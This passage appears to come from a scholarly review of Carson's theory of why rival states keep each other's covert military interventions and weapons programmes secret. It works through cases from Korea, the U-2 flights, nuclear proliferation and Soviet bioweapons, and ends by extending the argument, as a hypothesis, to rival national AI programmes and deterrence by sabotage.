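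This is some of the best evidence against Carson's view of domestic pressure, though the circumstances were unusual. Most Americans had already turned against the war in Iraq, and within days of the first briefing President Bush softened the accusation by saying he did not know whether Iran's top leaders had ordered the shipments. In the book's conclusion, Carson calls his findings on Iraq necessarily preliminary.

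### What the archives may be missing

Governments often want a secret operation to stay secret after it ends, and they may hide or destroy the files. Reiter warns in the roundtable that the surviving evidence is probably thinnest for small interventions, recent ones and those by authoritarian states. Half a century after the Vietnam War, there was still no official account of the Soviet role and no reliable count of the Soviet troops who took part or died.

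Gaps in the historical record matter most for Carson's claim that major powers almost always detect one another's covert interventions. Suppose there were 100 interventions and rivals detected 50 of them. If historians later learned of 90 percent of the detected ones and 10 percent of the others, they would know of 45 detected interventions and 5 undetected ones. They would conclude that rivals detect 90 percent of interventions, when the true figure is 50 percent.

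Missing records may also lead us to underestimate how common collusion is. Successful collusion leaves only classified files, without the newspaper reports that follow exposure, so historians are more likely to miss a case that supports Carson than one that counts against him. Carson accepts that the data are poor, and says that two standard datasets, Militarized Interstate Disputes and Correlates of War, are wrong about who fought in some wars because they leave out covert participants.

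No one seems to have tested collusion statistically across many wars yet. O'Rourke's 2018 book draws on a dataset of American attempts at regime change between 1947 and 1989. Preble reports that more than 60 percent of the covert ones failed and that most did not stay covert. But the dataset covers only one intervening country and was not designed to show when rivals kept quiet. The main quantitative evidence since then has come from survey experiments such as Bloch and McManus's, which measure how the public reacts rather than what governments do. A proper test would need a list of detected interventions, both exposed and concealed, with the risk of escalation in each scored by someone who did not know how the detecting state had reacted.

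### Whether leaders create the risk themselves

Carson says leaders hide interventions that carry a high risk of escalation. Weeks objects that the leaders chose those risky interventions in the first place. If autocrats are both more reckless and more secretive, as she suggests, risk and secrecy will be correlated even if neither causes the other. The more interesting question may then be why some leaders get themselves into situations where secrecy is so attractive.

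Carson replies that no leader controls the risk alone, because opponents and third parties contribute to it. The Korean War supports his point. Stalin added to the danger he faced in November 1950 by sending pilots, but it came largely from Truman's decision to send troops north towards the Chinese border and Mao's decision to fight them.

Weeks's objection is also weaker against the theory's account of collusion. A state that detects a rival's intervention does not choose whether the rival intervenes or how dangerous the intervention is. Washington did not decide that Soviet pilots would fly over the Yalu, so American recklessness is a poor explanation for its silence about them. The evidence on collusion may therefore be more trustworthy than the evidence on why states intervene covertly, even though there is less of it.

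### Large missions and modest stakes

The amount of force an ally needs can determine whether a state intervenes openly or covertly, before anyone considers escalation. Reiter argues that the Soviet Union could keep its part in the Vietnam War small and covert because North Vietnam was holding its own in a largely guerrilla war. South Vietnam was losing, and only a massive American ground force had a chance of saving it. Carson calls Reiter's point about size "almost certainly true" but notes that governments can still deny a visible operation.

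Such denials make the 16 interventions harder to classify. Reiter thinks interventions fall along a scale from overt to covert. China's army of "volunteers" was close to the overt end, and the Condor Legion, which Germany made real efforts to hide, was nearer the middle. Reclassifying one or two borderline cases would noticeably change a score of 12 out of 16.

Schuessler points out that the major powers could tolerate losing these wars, which suggests that modest stakes explain more than Carson admits. Preble asks more bluntly why, if escalation was such a danger, the interveners took any risk over places that mattered so little to them.

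The stakes may not always have been modest. Reiter says the interveners in the Spanish Civil War had no very strong preference about who won, but Roberts writes that no foreign cause was closer to Stalin's heart or more strategically important. Stalin still kept his intervention small and hidden.

Modest stakes also explain restraint better than they explain secrecy. A government that can accept losing might send a small force openly, or send nothing, but it still needs a reason to conceal its rival's pilots. Fear of escalation is one reason, and the fear of looking weak that Shulsky describes is another.

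### When governments expose a rival on purpose

In the months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States repeatedly published intelligence about Russia's plans. President Biden first sent the head of the CIA to Moscow with a private warning in November 2021. In December, officials described Russian plans for an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. They then accused Russia of preparing a sabotage operation that it could blame on Ukraine, and later of planning to film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext for war.

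Carson's theory concerns covert intervention in a war already under way, so it does not strictly cover these disclosures, in which Washington exposed preparations for an open invasion. His conditions for silence were also mostly absent. Commercial satellites had photographed the Russian build-up, so there was little left to conceal. Biden had publicly ruled out sending American troops to fight in Ukraine, which reduced the danger that publicity would draw him into the war. The expected benefit of exposure was also large, because it would prepare allies to impose sanctions and make a Russian pretext harder to believe. President Putin had denied planning an invasion, so he could still have called one off without admitting a retreat, but he invaded anyway.

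The earlier fighting in eastern Ukraine is a better test, because Russia was intervening covertly in an existing war. In August 2014 NATO published satellite pictures of what it said were Russian artillery units inside Ukraine. The theory predicts that alliance leaders would have kept quiet if they had seriously feared that their publics would push them into fighting Russia. They may not have feared this, since NATO had no troops in the war and few people in member countries wanted to send any.

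North Korea's deployment to Russia ten years later resembles the Soviet air campaign in Korea more closely. In the autumn of 2024, North Korean soldiers went to fight Ukrainian forces in Russia's Kursk region, wearing Russian uniforms and carrying false Russian papers. Ukraine publicised the deployment. On 18 October South Korea's intelligence service said that 1,500 soldiers had reached Russia and released satellite pictures. The United States waited until 23 October to confirm the troops' presence, and the White House put their number at 3,000 or more.

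Ukraine had no reason to keep this secret. It was fighting for survival and hoped the news would bring more help, so it did not share the interest in restraint that collusion requires. South Korea had reason to speak too, because its main enemy was gaining combat experience and perhaps Russian technology. Both governments had already gone public by the time Washington did. Carson's condition that other states that detect the secret must also keep quiet therefore explains the American confirmation, but not why Ukraine and South Korea spoke first. Predicting that would have required knowing how much each stood to gain from publicity.

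Escalation did follow. In November Biden allowed Ukraine to fire American long-range missiles into Russia, and officials told reporters that the North Korean troops were one reason. Russia answered by firing a new type of ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. This is the kind of exchange Carson warns about, although the White House would have had a military reason to respond even if the deployment had stayed secret. Russia and North Korea finally acknowledged the troops in April 2025, when Moscow said it had recaptured the Kursk region, and both governments praised them as heroes.

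## Silence about a rival's weapons and surveillance technology

Governments have sometimes also kept quiet after discovering what weapons a rival is building or what technology it uses to spy. Such a discovery leaves no dead soldiers to avenge, so publicizing it is less likely to prompt calls for a counterattack and more likely to prompt calls, at home and in third countries, to build the same thing.

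### The U-2 flights

In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union open their skies to each other's aircraft. CIA director Allen Dulles recalled in *Statement by Mr. Allen W. Dulles to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee* that Moscow summarily rejected the idea. A year later the CIA began flying U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union without permission, at nearly 70,000 feet.

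The Soviet government knew about the U-2 flights from the first day. Alexander Orlov, a retired colonel of the Soviet air defence forces, says in his memoir *The U-2 Program* that radar followed the early flights with some gaps, and that the fighters sent after them could not climb high enough. Pedlow and Welzenbach (1998) report in the CIA's own history, *The CIA and the U-2 Program, 1954-1974*, that analysts found tiny images in the U-2's photographs of these fighters climbing, flipping over and falling away.

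Moscow grew quieter about the U-2 flights as they went on. On 10 July 1956 it protested in a note that set out the routes of the first two. The State Department published the note along with its own reply, which truthfully denied that any "military planes" were involved. When a U-2 crossed into Soviet Armenia that November, Moscow protested in secret. In September 1959, two months after another flight deep into Soviet territory, Nikita Khrushchev toured the United States and boasted to Eisenhower about Soviet missiles but did not mention the planes. On 9 April 1960 a U-2 spent six hours over some of the most secret sites in the Soviet Union, and Moscow did not protest.

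Eisenhower had his own reasons for secrecy. He told Dulles in July 1956 that if the Soviets had done this to the United States, "the reaction would be drastic". He also feared that Americans would be shocked to learn that their government was breaking international law. Losing their confidence, he said, would be worse than any Soviet protest. This was a fear of public disapproval at home rather than of Carson's hawks. Eisenhower also worried about Soviet retaliation, for instance against Western access to Berlin.

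Embarrassment explains Soviet silence at least as well as collusion does. Khrushchev could not complain loudly without admitting that American planes were crossing his country and that he could not stop them. According to Orlov, who served on the commission that investigated the April 1960 failure, Khrushchev was indignant because events had undercut his claims about Soviet readiness.

Moscow's response to American spy balloons points the same way. Early in 1956 the US Air Force released 516 camera-carrying balloons to drift across the Soviet bloc, with a cover story about weather research. Soviet forces recovered many of them, and Moscow displayed the wreckage to the world's press. Fear of escalation would have been about as strong a reason for silence about the balloons as about the U-2, but the difference was that the Soviets could catch the balloons.

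On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 near Sverdlovsk, and on 5 May Khrushchev broke his silence and announced it. He let American officials elaborate a story about a lost weather plane before revealing that the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, was alive. The CIA's *Soviet Version of the U-2 Incident* summarises a Soviet book on the affair that reprinted his speeches and the protest notes to Washington and Turkey.

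Even then, Khrushchev left Eisenhower a way out by saying he was willing to believe the president had not known about the flights. Eisenhower took responsibility on 11 May. When the leaders met in Paris, Khrushchev demanded an apology and did not get one, and the summit collapsed. Historians disagree about how much the summit would have achieved if it had gone ahead. But the sequence supports Carson's view of acknowledgement, since the quarrel became much harder to settle once the president had personally taken responsibility for the flights.

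The Americans had also misread the silence. The Soviets were saying nothing while they worked on a way to shoot the planes down. Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, said later that the lack of a Soviet protest in April was "virtually inviting us to repeat the sortie". In March, Air Force experts had warned that the newest Soviet missile had a high probability of hitting a plane at 70,000 feet if its crews had enough warning, but Pedlow and Welzenbach think past Soviet failures had made the project staff overconfident.

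### Satellites

Reconnaissance satellites are a better example of rivals tolerating each other's spying. In August 1960 the United States recovered its first film from a Corona satellite, and that single mission photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. In 1962 Moscow asked the United Nations to declare spying from space incompatible with peaceful purposes, but it had dropped the demand by the end of 1963.

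In *The Long Peace* (1987), the historian John Lewis Gaddis describes what followed as a tacit arrangement that neither side had designed. Washington stopped talking about its satellites and Moscow stopped complaining about them. In arms treaties signed in 1972, each government promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", a phrase that let them protect the satellites without mentioning them. Jimmy Carter became the first American president to publicly confirm that the country photographed others from space, in 1978.

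The American reason for reticence is fairly clear. Officials thought that boasting about spy satellites would force Moscow to respond, as the U-2 affair had. Moscow's reasons are less certain. It had begun flying its own spy satellites in 1962, so a ban would have restricted it too, and it had no reliable way to shoot down American ones. Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, had also set an awkward precedent in October 1957 by crossing dozens of countries without their permission. Any of these would explain why Moscow dropped its objection. A wish to avoid a public quarrel would also explain why both governments said so little for years afterwards.

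The satellites did no lasting damage to the balance between the two powers, because both had them and could use them to check that the other was not racing ahead. Weapons rarely benefit both sides in this way.

### Sputnik and the missile gap

The Soviet government publicised Sputnik as widely as it could. The rocket that launched it was also an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American politicians and newspapers began to speak of a "missile gap", and in early 1959 the secretary of defence told senators that the Soviet Union might have three times as many ICBMs as the United States in the early 1960s.

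Eisenhower doubted it, partly because of photographs he could not disclose. He had faced a similar claim in 1956, when the Air Force said that the Soviet Union had almost 100 Bison heavy bombers. The U-2 found none at the nine bases it photographed that July, and Eisenhower used the evidence to turn down requests for more American bombers. But when the CIA lowered its estimates that November, it could not explain why, and some members of Congress suspected that the White House had ordered the change to save money.

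The same thing happened with missiles. In January 1960 the secretary of defence, the Air Force chief of staff and Dulles each gave the Senate a different figure for deployed Soviet missiles. Senators questioned Dulles sharply because he could not say that his figure came partly from U-2 flights.

Secrecy therefore helped the hawks, although Carson expects it to weaken them. The public had already heard the alarming news from the rival, and the American government was concealing the evidence that might have calmed people down. Silence about a rival's capability helps hawks whenever the public overestimates the rival's strength.

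Publishing the photographs would have helped only partly, though. They settled the argument about bombers but not the one about missiles, because the flights had covered too little of the Soviet Union. In early 1960 the Air Force still thought the Soviets might have deployed 100 missiles, while the Army, the Navy and the CIA doubted that they had deployed any, though all of them had the same pictures. Belief in a missile gap survived the public exposure of the U-2 that May, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap that autumn.

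In September 1961 American intelligence used satellite photographs to estimate that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 long-range missile launchers. Later evidence suggests that only about four were operational. The following month the deputy secretary of defence, Roswell Gilpatric, deliberately exposed this weakness in a speech announcing that the United States was well ahead. Some historians think the humiliation helped persuade Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba in 1962, though he also wanted to defend Cuba and make up for his shortage of long-range missiles.

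By then, the public alarm had helped to create NASA and a large federal programme for science education, and had strengthened the case for building American missiles quickly. Kennedy's administration kept building them after it learned that the missile gap didn't exist, so fear of the gap can't have been the only reason for the build-up.

### Why Washington hid other countries' nuclear programmes

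Carnegie and Carson ask why the United States, which led efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, sometimes concealed other countries' attempts to get them. A government enforcing a rule would normally gain by exposing those who break it, since exposure lets it organise punishment and reassures everyone else. Carnegie and Carson argue that publicity can also do harm in two ways. A country that learns of a neighbour's bomb may want its own for protection (the "threat mechanism"). Any country that learns of many violations may conclude that the rule is weak and breaking it would bring little disgrace (the "pessimism mechanism").

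Their formal model has three states: one that may build a bomb, a neighbour that may follow, and an enforcer that knows more than the neighbour does. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose the neighbour would gain 2 from having its own bomb, another 6 in security if the first state also has one, and 5 from keeping to the rules. If it thinks the chance that the first state has a bomb is *x*, it will build one when

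2 + 6*x* > 5

that is, when *x* is above 0.5. Exposure raises *x* to 1. If the first state won't give up its bomb, the neighbour then builds one too, so the enforcer does better to keep quiet.

But the neighbour knows that the enforcer might be hiding something. Suppose 40 percent of states in the first state's position would build a bomb, and half of those would give it up if exposed. The enforcer exposes that half and conceals the rest. It therefore says nothing 80 percent of the time, and in a quarter of those cases the state has a bomb, so *x* = 0.25 and the neighbour holds back.

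Now suppose 70 percent would build. When the neighbour hears nothing, there is a bomb in 35 of every 65 cases, or 54 percent, so it arms whenever the enforcer is silent. That means it arms in 65 percent of all cases, including many in which there was no bomb. If the enforcer always reported what it found, the neighbour would arm in only 35 percent. Discretion therefore works only while violations seem rare, because once they seem common it leads the neighbour to arm more often. Carnegie and Carson suggest that such fears may help explain why governments strengthened the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, after the 1991 Gulf War revealed an Iraqi programme that Washington had played down.

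For simplicity, the model assumes that a state's willingness to obey does not depend on how many other states obey. The model therefore leaves out the pessimism mechanism, and the evidence for that mechanism comes from documents.

They tested the argument on 13 secret nuclear programmes active after 1967, using declassified American files. They expected the United States to conceal a programme only if it thought exposure was unlikely to stop the programme and likely to make other states follow.

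| | Washington thought exposure would probably work | Washington thought exposure would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk that others would follow** | Algeria, Libya | Argentina, Brazil |
| **High risk that others would follow** | Iraq after 1990, North Korea, South Korea, Taiwan | India, Iraq before 1990, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa |

As predicted, Washington concealed the five programmes in the bottom right-hand cell and publicised the other eight. A random choice of five from the 13 would match that list about once in 1,287 tries. But the people who judged how risky each case was also knew how Washington had reacted, which makes the match less impressive.

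Cases counted as "publicised" also include a lot of quiet behaviour. American officials thought it would be unwise to criticise South Korea, an ally, openly. They consulted the countries that might sell South Korea nuclear equipment, leaked the story to reporters, and threatened to cut aid. South Korea suspended its programme in 1976, about two years after starting it. Carson would probably not call these actions exposure if they happened in a war, but they count as publicity here.

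Washington often had other motives for silence. American law required sanctions against countries that pursued nuclear weapons, so admitting what Pakistan was doing would have endangered aid to Pakistan, through which the CIA was arming the Afghan rebels. Carnegie and Carson accept that more than one motive could, on its own, explain the silence about Pakistan. They reject the idea that Washington was generally protecting its friends, since it also kept quiet about India and Iraq, which were not allies. They also doubt that it was hiding its inability to stop these programmes, because it publicised those of Argentina and Brazil even though it expected its efforts to stop them to fail.

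In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), Carnegie and Carson turn to a more ordinary reason for silence: governments want to reveal violations but hold back because they would expose how they found out. Their later *Secrets in Global Governance* extends the point to sensitive commercial information. They argue that an international body that can keep secrets eases the problem, because it can act on intelligence without publishing it. Protecting the source would let these governments speak, but it would not change the mind of a government that stays silent because it fears a neighbour's reaction.

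### Israel and its neighbours

The Israeli nuclear programme is their fullest case. As early as 1961, American intelligence expected Israel to have a weapon by 1966 or 1967, and by 1969 it had concluded that Israel had one. That September, President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir privately reached an understanding. Israel agreed not to test a weapon or declare that it had one, and the United States probably agreed to stop pressing it to disarm.

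Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had written that summer that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". He thought Washington had no way to make Israel give up its weapons and could at best persuade it to keep them secret. His colleagues feared that Arab governments would ask Moscow for a nuclear guarantee or refuse to join the new Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that more distant countries would be encouraged to seek their own bombs. One State Department memo predicted that the news would leak gradually, but officials hoped that doubt about Israel's weapons might delay other countries' bombs by five to ten years.

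A motive for silence is rarely written down so plainly. Officials feared other countries' reactions, but Carnegie and Carson note that they also worried about being blamed for letting Israel build the bomb. Israel was also a friend, so two partners were keeping this secret from others. The behavior of Israel's enemies is a closer parallel to the Korean air war.

Arab leaders knew about Israel's nuclear program. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, warned publicly of an Israeli bomb in 1960. *The New York Times* reported in July 1970 that American officials assumed Israel had one. In 1986 a former technician, Mordechai Vanunu, gave *The Sunday Times* photographs from inside the plant at Dimona. Arab governments complained at the United Nations and called for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons, which Egypt and Iran had first proposed in 1974. But Egypt, the strongest of them, did not build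 a bomb, and in 1981 it ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

In *The Worst-Kept Secret* (2010), the historian Avner Cohen treats Israel's refusal to admit its nuclear arsenal as something its neighbours could tolerate. An Arab leader could tell his public that the weapons were unproven, but an Israeli announcement would have forced him to explain why he had no answer to them. Carnegie and Carson also see hints that Arab citizens' reactions affected how likely their governments were to seek a bomb.

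This is plausible but hard to prove, since the archives of most Arab governments are closed. Egypt had other reasons for restraint. It was short of money, Moscow would not sell it a bomb, and after 1979 it had a peace treaty and American aid to protect. Ambiguity also did not restrain everyone. Iraq and Libya tried to build nuclear weapons, and Syria was building the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

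The leaks of 1970 and 1986 did not set off the race that Washington feared in 1969. Either press reports matter much less than an official admission, as Carson would expect, or American officials had exaggerated the danger.

### The tests of 1998

India and Pakistan went from nuclear ambiguity to open declaration within a single month. India had exploded what it called a peaceful device in 1974, and by the late 1980s each government believed the other could assemble a bomb, but neither had declared itself a nuclear power. In a 1975 study quoted by Carnegie and Carson, the CIA had recommended this kind of ambiguity because other countries would then react to suspicion rather than to "the demonstrated certainty of nuclear debuts".

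India set off five nuclear explosions on 11 and 13 May 1998 and announced them. The tests told Pakistani generals little about India that they had not already assumed, but crowds and opposition politicians now demanded that Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, respond. President Clinton telephoned Sharif repeatedly and offered aid. He also sent Strobe Talbott to Islamabad. In *Engaging India* (2004), Talbott recalls Sharif telling him that if Pakistan did not test, an Islamic fundamentalist would be in Sharif's chair on Talbott's next visit. Pakistan tested on 28 and 30 May.

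Sharif had reason to exaggerate the pressure on him, since it gave him an excuse to test and let him ask for more in return for restraint. The army also wanted to prove that its designs worked. But these motives had existed for years, and Pakistan tested only 17 days after India's first announcement. This is the clearest case here of publicity about a capability causing a rival to match it.

Disclosure can also damage the source it depends on, as an earlier episode shows. In 1995 American satellites spotted preparations at the Indian nuclear test site. American officials raised them privately with New Delhi, *The New York Times* reported them that December, and India called off the test. The episode taught Indian engineers what the satellites could see. In 1998 they worked at night and returned equipment to its original place each morning, and the tests surprised the CIA.

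India and Pakistan fought a limited war in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, after Pakistan sent soldiers across the Line of Control and claimed they were local militants. Some scholars think the 1998 nuclear tests encouraged Pakistan by making it feel safe from a large Indian response. Others point out that its army had considered such an operation long before the tests.

### A private complaint about biological weapons

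In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a laboratory in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. He told British intelligence that his institute was part of Biopreparat, a huge secret programme that was working on germs such as antibiotic-resistant plague. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned all such work, and the Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, along with Britain and the United States.

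The British and American governments did not publish what he said. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), their ambassadors in Moscow privately delivered a joint protest on 14 May 1990. Soviet papers that Hoffman obtained show that the Politburo member responsible for military industry sent Mikhail Gorbachev a written account of the programme the next day. President Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher each raised the programme with Gorbachev in June.

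Britain and the United States had a lot to lose from a scandal. They were negotiating with Gorbachev over German unification and cuts in conventional and nuclear forces, and the US Senate might have refused to ratify agreements with a government that was cheating so badly. They also feared weakening Gorbachev against hardliners in Moscow. This resembles Carson's argument because the two governments kept a rival's secret partly to protect its leader from his own hawks, but here they wanted to save a diplomatic settlement. They also had a source to protect, though the Soviet authorities knew that Pasechnik had gone and could guess what he was saying.

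The United States had made the general accusation before. In March 1980, when relations were already terrible after the invasion of Afghanistan, it publicly questioned an anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk, and the Reagan administration later formally accused Moscow of breaking the treaty. Bush and Thatcher held back the evidence that would have made the charge hard to dismiss.

Their approach partly worked. In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites, and although their hosts were evasive, they saw enough to confirm their suspicions. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it to stop. But Gorbachev's government had denied the programme's existence for as long as it held power, and foreign inspectors never got into the military laboratories. The United States still says that Russia has an offensive programme. No one can know whether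 a public accusation in 1990 would have opened those laboratories or ended the talks and left the programme untouched.

### Acts end, but capabilities accumulate

The harm Soviet pilots could do in Korea was limited and ended with the armistice, so if Washington's silence about them was a mistake, its consequences were confined to one war. Silence about a rival's weapons programme can do more lasting harm, because the programme keeps growing and whatever it has produced remains after the secret comes out.

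Suppose a covert intervention does its target 1 unit of harm a year, while a secret programme adds 1 unit a year to its owner's lasting advantage. After ten years of silence, the intervention has done 10 units of harm. The programme's owner has had an advantage of 1 in the first year, 2 in the second and so on, which adds up to 55, and it begins the eleventh year 10 units ahead. If the war then ends and both secrets come out, the intervention stops doing harm at once, but the programme's owner keeps its 10-unit lead.

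The comparison exaggerates the disadvantage of silence in some cases. A country that can already destroy its enemy gains little from another hundred warheads. The rival that keeps quiet may also be working on an answer, as Moscow was with its anti-aircraft missiles, so its silence need not mean it is falling behind. And if a programme can't be stopped, as Kissinger believed of Israel's in 1969, silence gives up no chance of stopping it.

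But it may be possible to stop a programme early on, even if no one can stop it years later. Carnegie and Carson observe that Washington usually had more leverage over less advanced programmes, and South Korea gave way when its programme had barely begun. A government that has just discovered a rival's weapons programme is therefore in a worse position than one that has discovered a rival's pilots. During the Korean War, Washington could wait to see whether the pilots kept their distance, and still speak out later if they didn't. With a weapons programme, the chance of stopping it tends to disappear while the government waits for evidence that would justify speaking out.

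## How the argument would apply to rival AI programmes

AI research builds on itself much as a weapons programme does, so a government that stays silent about a rival's advance may lose more than Washington lost by keeping quiet about Soviet pilots. It might still have Carson's reason for silence. He argues that his logic should apply wherever rivals fear the same mutually damaging outcome, and in the conclusion of *Secret Wars* he extends it to cyberconflict and to violence within states. Nobody seems to have applied it to AI in print, and no known case shows two governments keeping quiet about an AI advance for this reason, so the application is still a hypothesis.

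### Matching the parts

| Part of the theory | Korea in 1951 | Rival AI programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden act | Soviet pilots in combat | Unpublicized progress, a capability that a state or company has reached but not announced |
| Detector | American intelligence | A rival's intelligence service |
| Domestic hawks | People who wanted to bomb Manchuria | People who would demand a faster programme or an attack on the rival's |
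| Shared loss | A world war | A less careful race, or preventive sabotage (an attack to stop a project before it yields a decisive advantage) |

Suppose Chinese intelligence learns that an American company has secretly built a system that can do most of the work of the company's researchers. If Beijing publishes the news, Chinese officials who want a crash programme gain a strong argument for one, and some may call for an attack on the company's data centres. Americans who learn how far ahead their country is may press Washington to use the lead before it disappears. If the leaders of both countries would rather move carefully, each side has a reason to keep the news from people who would make that harder.

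The developer in this story is a company, which had no equivalent in the air war. Washington could truthfully say that the system was not the government's, but Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that this would reassure foreign governments. They cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing program built by the company DeepMind, as a sign of American state power. A rival may therefore hold Washington responsible for whatever an American company does.

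A rival would also find it harder to recognise restraint. Soviet pilots hid, but they also stayed away from the front, and American analysts could observe this restraint for two years. A company that holds back a new model may be testing it or hiding it from competitors. Its silence is almost no evidence of how a government would use the model.

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and they identify two problems. The first is that a state's behaviour today is poor evidence of what it would do once AI had made it far stronger, since an aggressive government could behave well until it had the advantage. The second is that the people in charge may change, or may come to want different things as dominance comes within reach. By contrast, Moscow's restraint in 1951 was decent evidence of how it would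 behave in 1952, because the air war was not about to make it dominant.

One remedy they discuss is a public promise, since breaking it would hurt a leader politically. They are unsure whether American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. In any case, a government can't make a detailed public promise about a capability that it and its rival are both hiding.

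Finally, each side in Korea knew that the other knew, whereas a company may not know that a foreign intelligence service has copied its files. The foreign government may still keep quiet because it fears escalation, which would count as collusion. But if the company's government doesn't know about the copying, it can't interpret that silence as restraint or keep quiet in return.

### The danger of preventive sabotage

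Governments might attack a rival's AI project because they fear it would give the rival what writers on the subject often call a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest define this as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. They think it is not at all clear that AI could provide such an advantage.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the major powers would not let a rival gain a monopoly on advanced AI. A state could covertly degrade a rival's training runs (the long computations that produce a model) or disable its data centres with physical attacks, and this threat would deter any power from openly seeking a monopoly. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back because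 each could destroy the other in reply. To keep it stable, they recommend clearly communicated ladders of escalation, data centres far from cities, and enough transparency for rivals to see what goes on inside those centres.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar regime, in which the threat of sabotage alone could lead states to police themselves and avoid provocative projects. The regime would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and do enough damage to it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* questions whether each side could see enough.

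Under MAIM, only governments need to see each other's projects. They can therefore stay silent towards the public, and MAIM's early stages may even depend on that silence. If the first covert attack on a training run became public, hawks in the victim state would want a visible reply, and the obvious options would be more escalatory. Putting data centres in remote places also helps limit escalation, because a government can't play down an attack that has killed hundreds of people in a city.

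But a threat of sabotage also has to be believable, and publicity can help with that. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the defence analyst Karl Mueller notes that a state trying to deter attacks on its AI industry could make commitments that are politically damaging to abandon, or put its facilities close to civilians so that a strike on them looks more likely to escalate. Either would make the threat of retaliation more credible but leave a leader less room to ignore an attack. Fearon focuses on the credibility gained in this trade-off, and Carson on the lost room to avoid escalation.

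Mueller defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), the volume's subject, as AI that does a broad range of important tasks better or more efficiently than people and can improve itself. For the AGI race to cause a war, he says, something about it must first make leaders interested in using force, and deterrence must then fail. His main point is that at both stages, leaders' beliefs about the technology's pace and power matter more than its real pace and power.

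Those beliefs could be badly wrong. In the same volume, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to give a state a perfect defence against a well-prepared nuclear rival, or confidence that it could disarm one in a first strike. Submarines and mobile launchers would still be hard to find, decoys would still be cheap, and no one could test such a complicated attack beforehand. If he is right, a leader who bombed a data centre to protect their country's nuclear deterrent would be starting a war over a mistake. Mueller accepts that leaders make such mistakes, and advises the country that is ahead not to oversell what AGI can do. He adds that the US government has little influence over such claims compared with companies that want to attract investment.

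Exposing a rival's progress could add to the overselling. A government that announces a rival's breakthrough usually wants legislators and allies to act, so it has a reason to make the breakthrough sound alarming. The rival's leaders may then take the alarm as preparation for an attack.

The harder problem for the hypothesis is that the motive for sabotage doesn't depend on publicity. When Washington learned that Soviet pilots were flying MiGs in Korea, it gained little new reason to want a bigger war. The danger was how other people would react if they found out. In AI, the discovery itself may be the reason to attack. If Chinese leaders concluded from secret intelligence that the United States was months away from a decisive advantage, they might order sabotage even if the public knew nothing of the intelligence and no one outside the leadership demanded action.

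Silence could still make a difference in less extreme cases, where leaders may think a rival's lead is tolerable, or doubt that it is real, but face critics who disagree. Patell and Guest make a similar point about reassurance. An adversary needs only enough reassurance to stay below the threshold for war if it is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is close to one, and whether the United States would abuse it. A domestic campaign for an attack might push such an adversary over that threshold. No one knows how many real cases would be like this. Patell and Guest note that writers differ dramatically on how likely preventive conflict is, with Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and a group led by Zachary Burdette at the low end.

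A state that detects a rival's AI programme might also keep quiet because it is copying the work. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to put the technology to better use. Preventive attacks would then be counterproductive, while espionage would be a priority. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against a race to superintelligence, points out that rivals may keep pace with the leading country if they can steal its research, and may attack if they can't. A rival that is successfully stealing has a strong reason to stay silent, since revealing what it knows would help the victim find the leak. Outsiders couldn't distinguish this silence from silence caused by fear of escalation.

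### Whether a victim of sabotage would stay silent

The victim of a covert attack on an AI project would face much the same choice as a state that discovers a covert intervention. The attacks Mueller describes range from missile strikes, which no state could carry out anonymously against American AI facilities, to sabotage so subtle that the victim might struggle to tell who was responsible, or even whether it had been sabotaged.

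Training runs also go wrong for ordinary reasons, so some victims of sabotage would say nothing because they hadn't noticed it. A historian who later found no public complaint could easily mistake their silence for collusion.

A government that did notice would have Carson's reason for silence, since an announcement would bring demands for retaliation. It would also reveal how far the project had got and that someone had got inside it, and the company might not want its investors to know about the intrusion. But an announcement could also win sympathy abroad, warn other laboratories and justify a response.

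The closest precedent is probably Israel's bombing of a Syrian reactor in 2007, when Syria also had a secret project to protect. But Syria was far too weak to fight Israel. The United States and China are much more evenly matched, so if one attacked the other's AI programme, the victim would have more ways to retaliate and its hawks would have a better case for doing so.

The victim could stay silent in public and still complain privately or answer with covert sabotage of its own, but it would need to know who attacked it to do either. Better attribution, which Mueller calls unequivocally desirable, would therefore be useful even to a government that never meant to publish the result.

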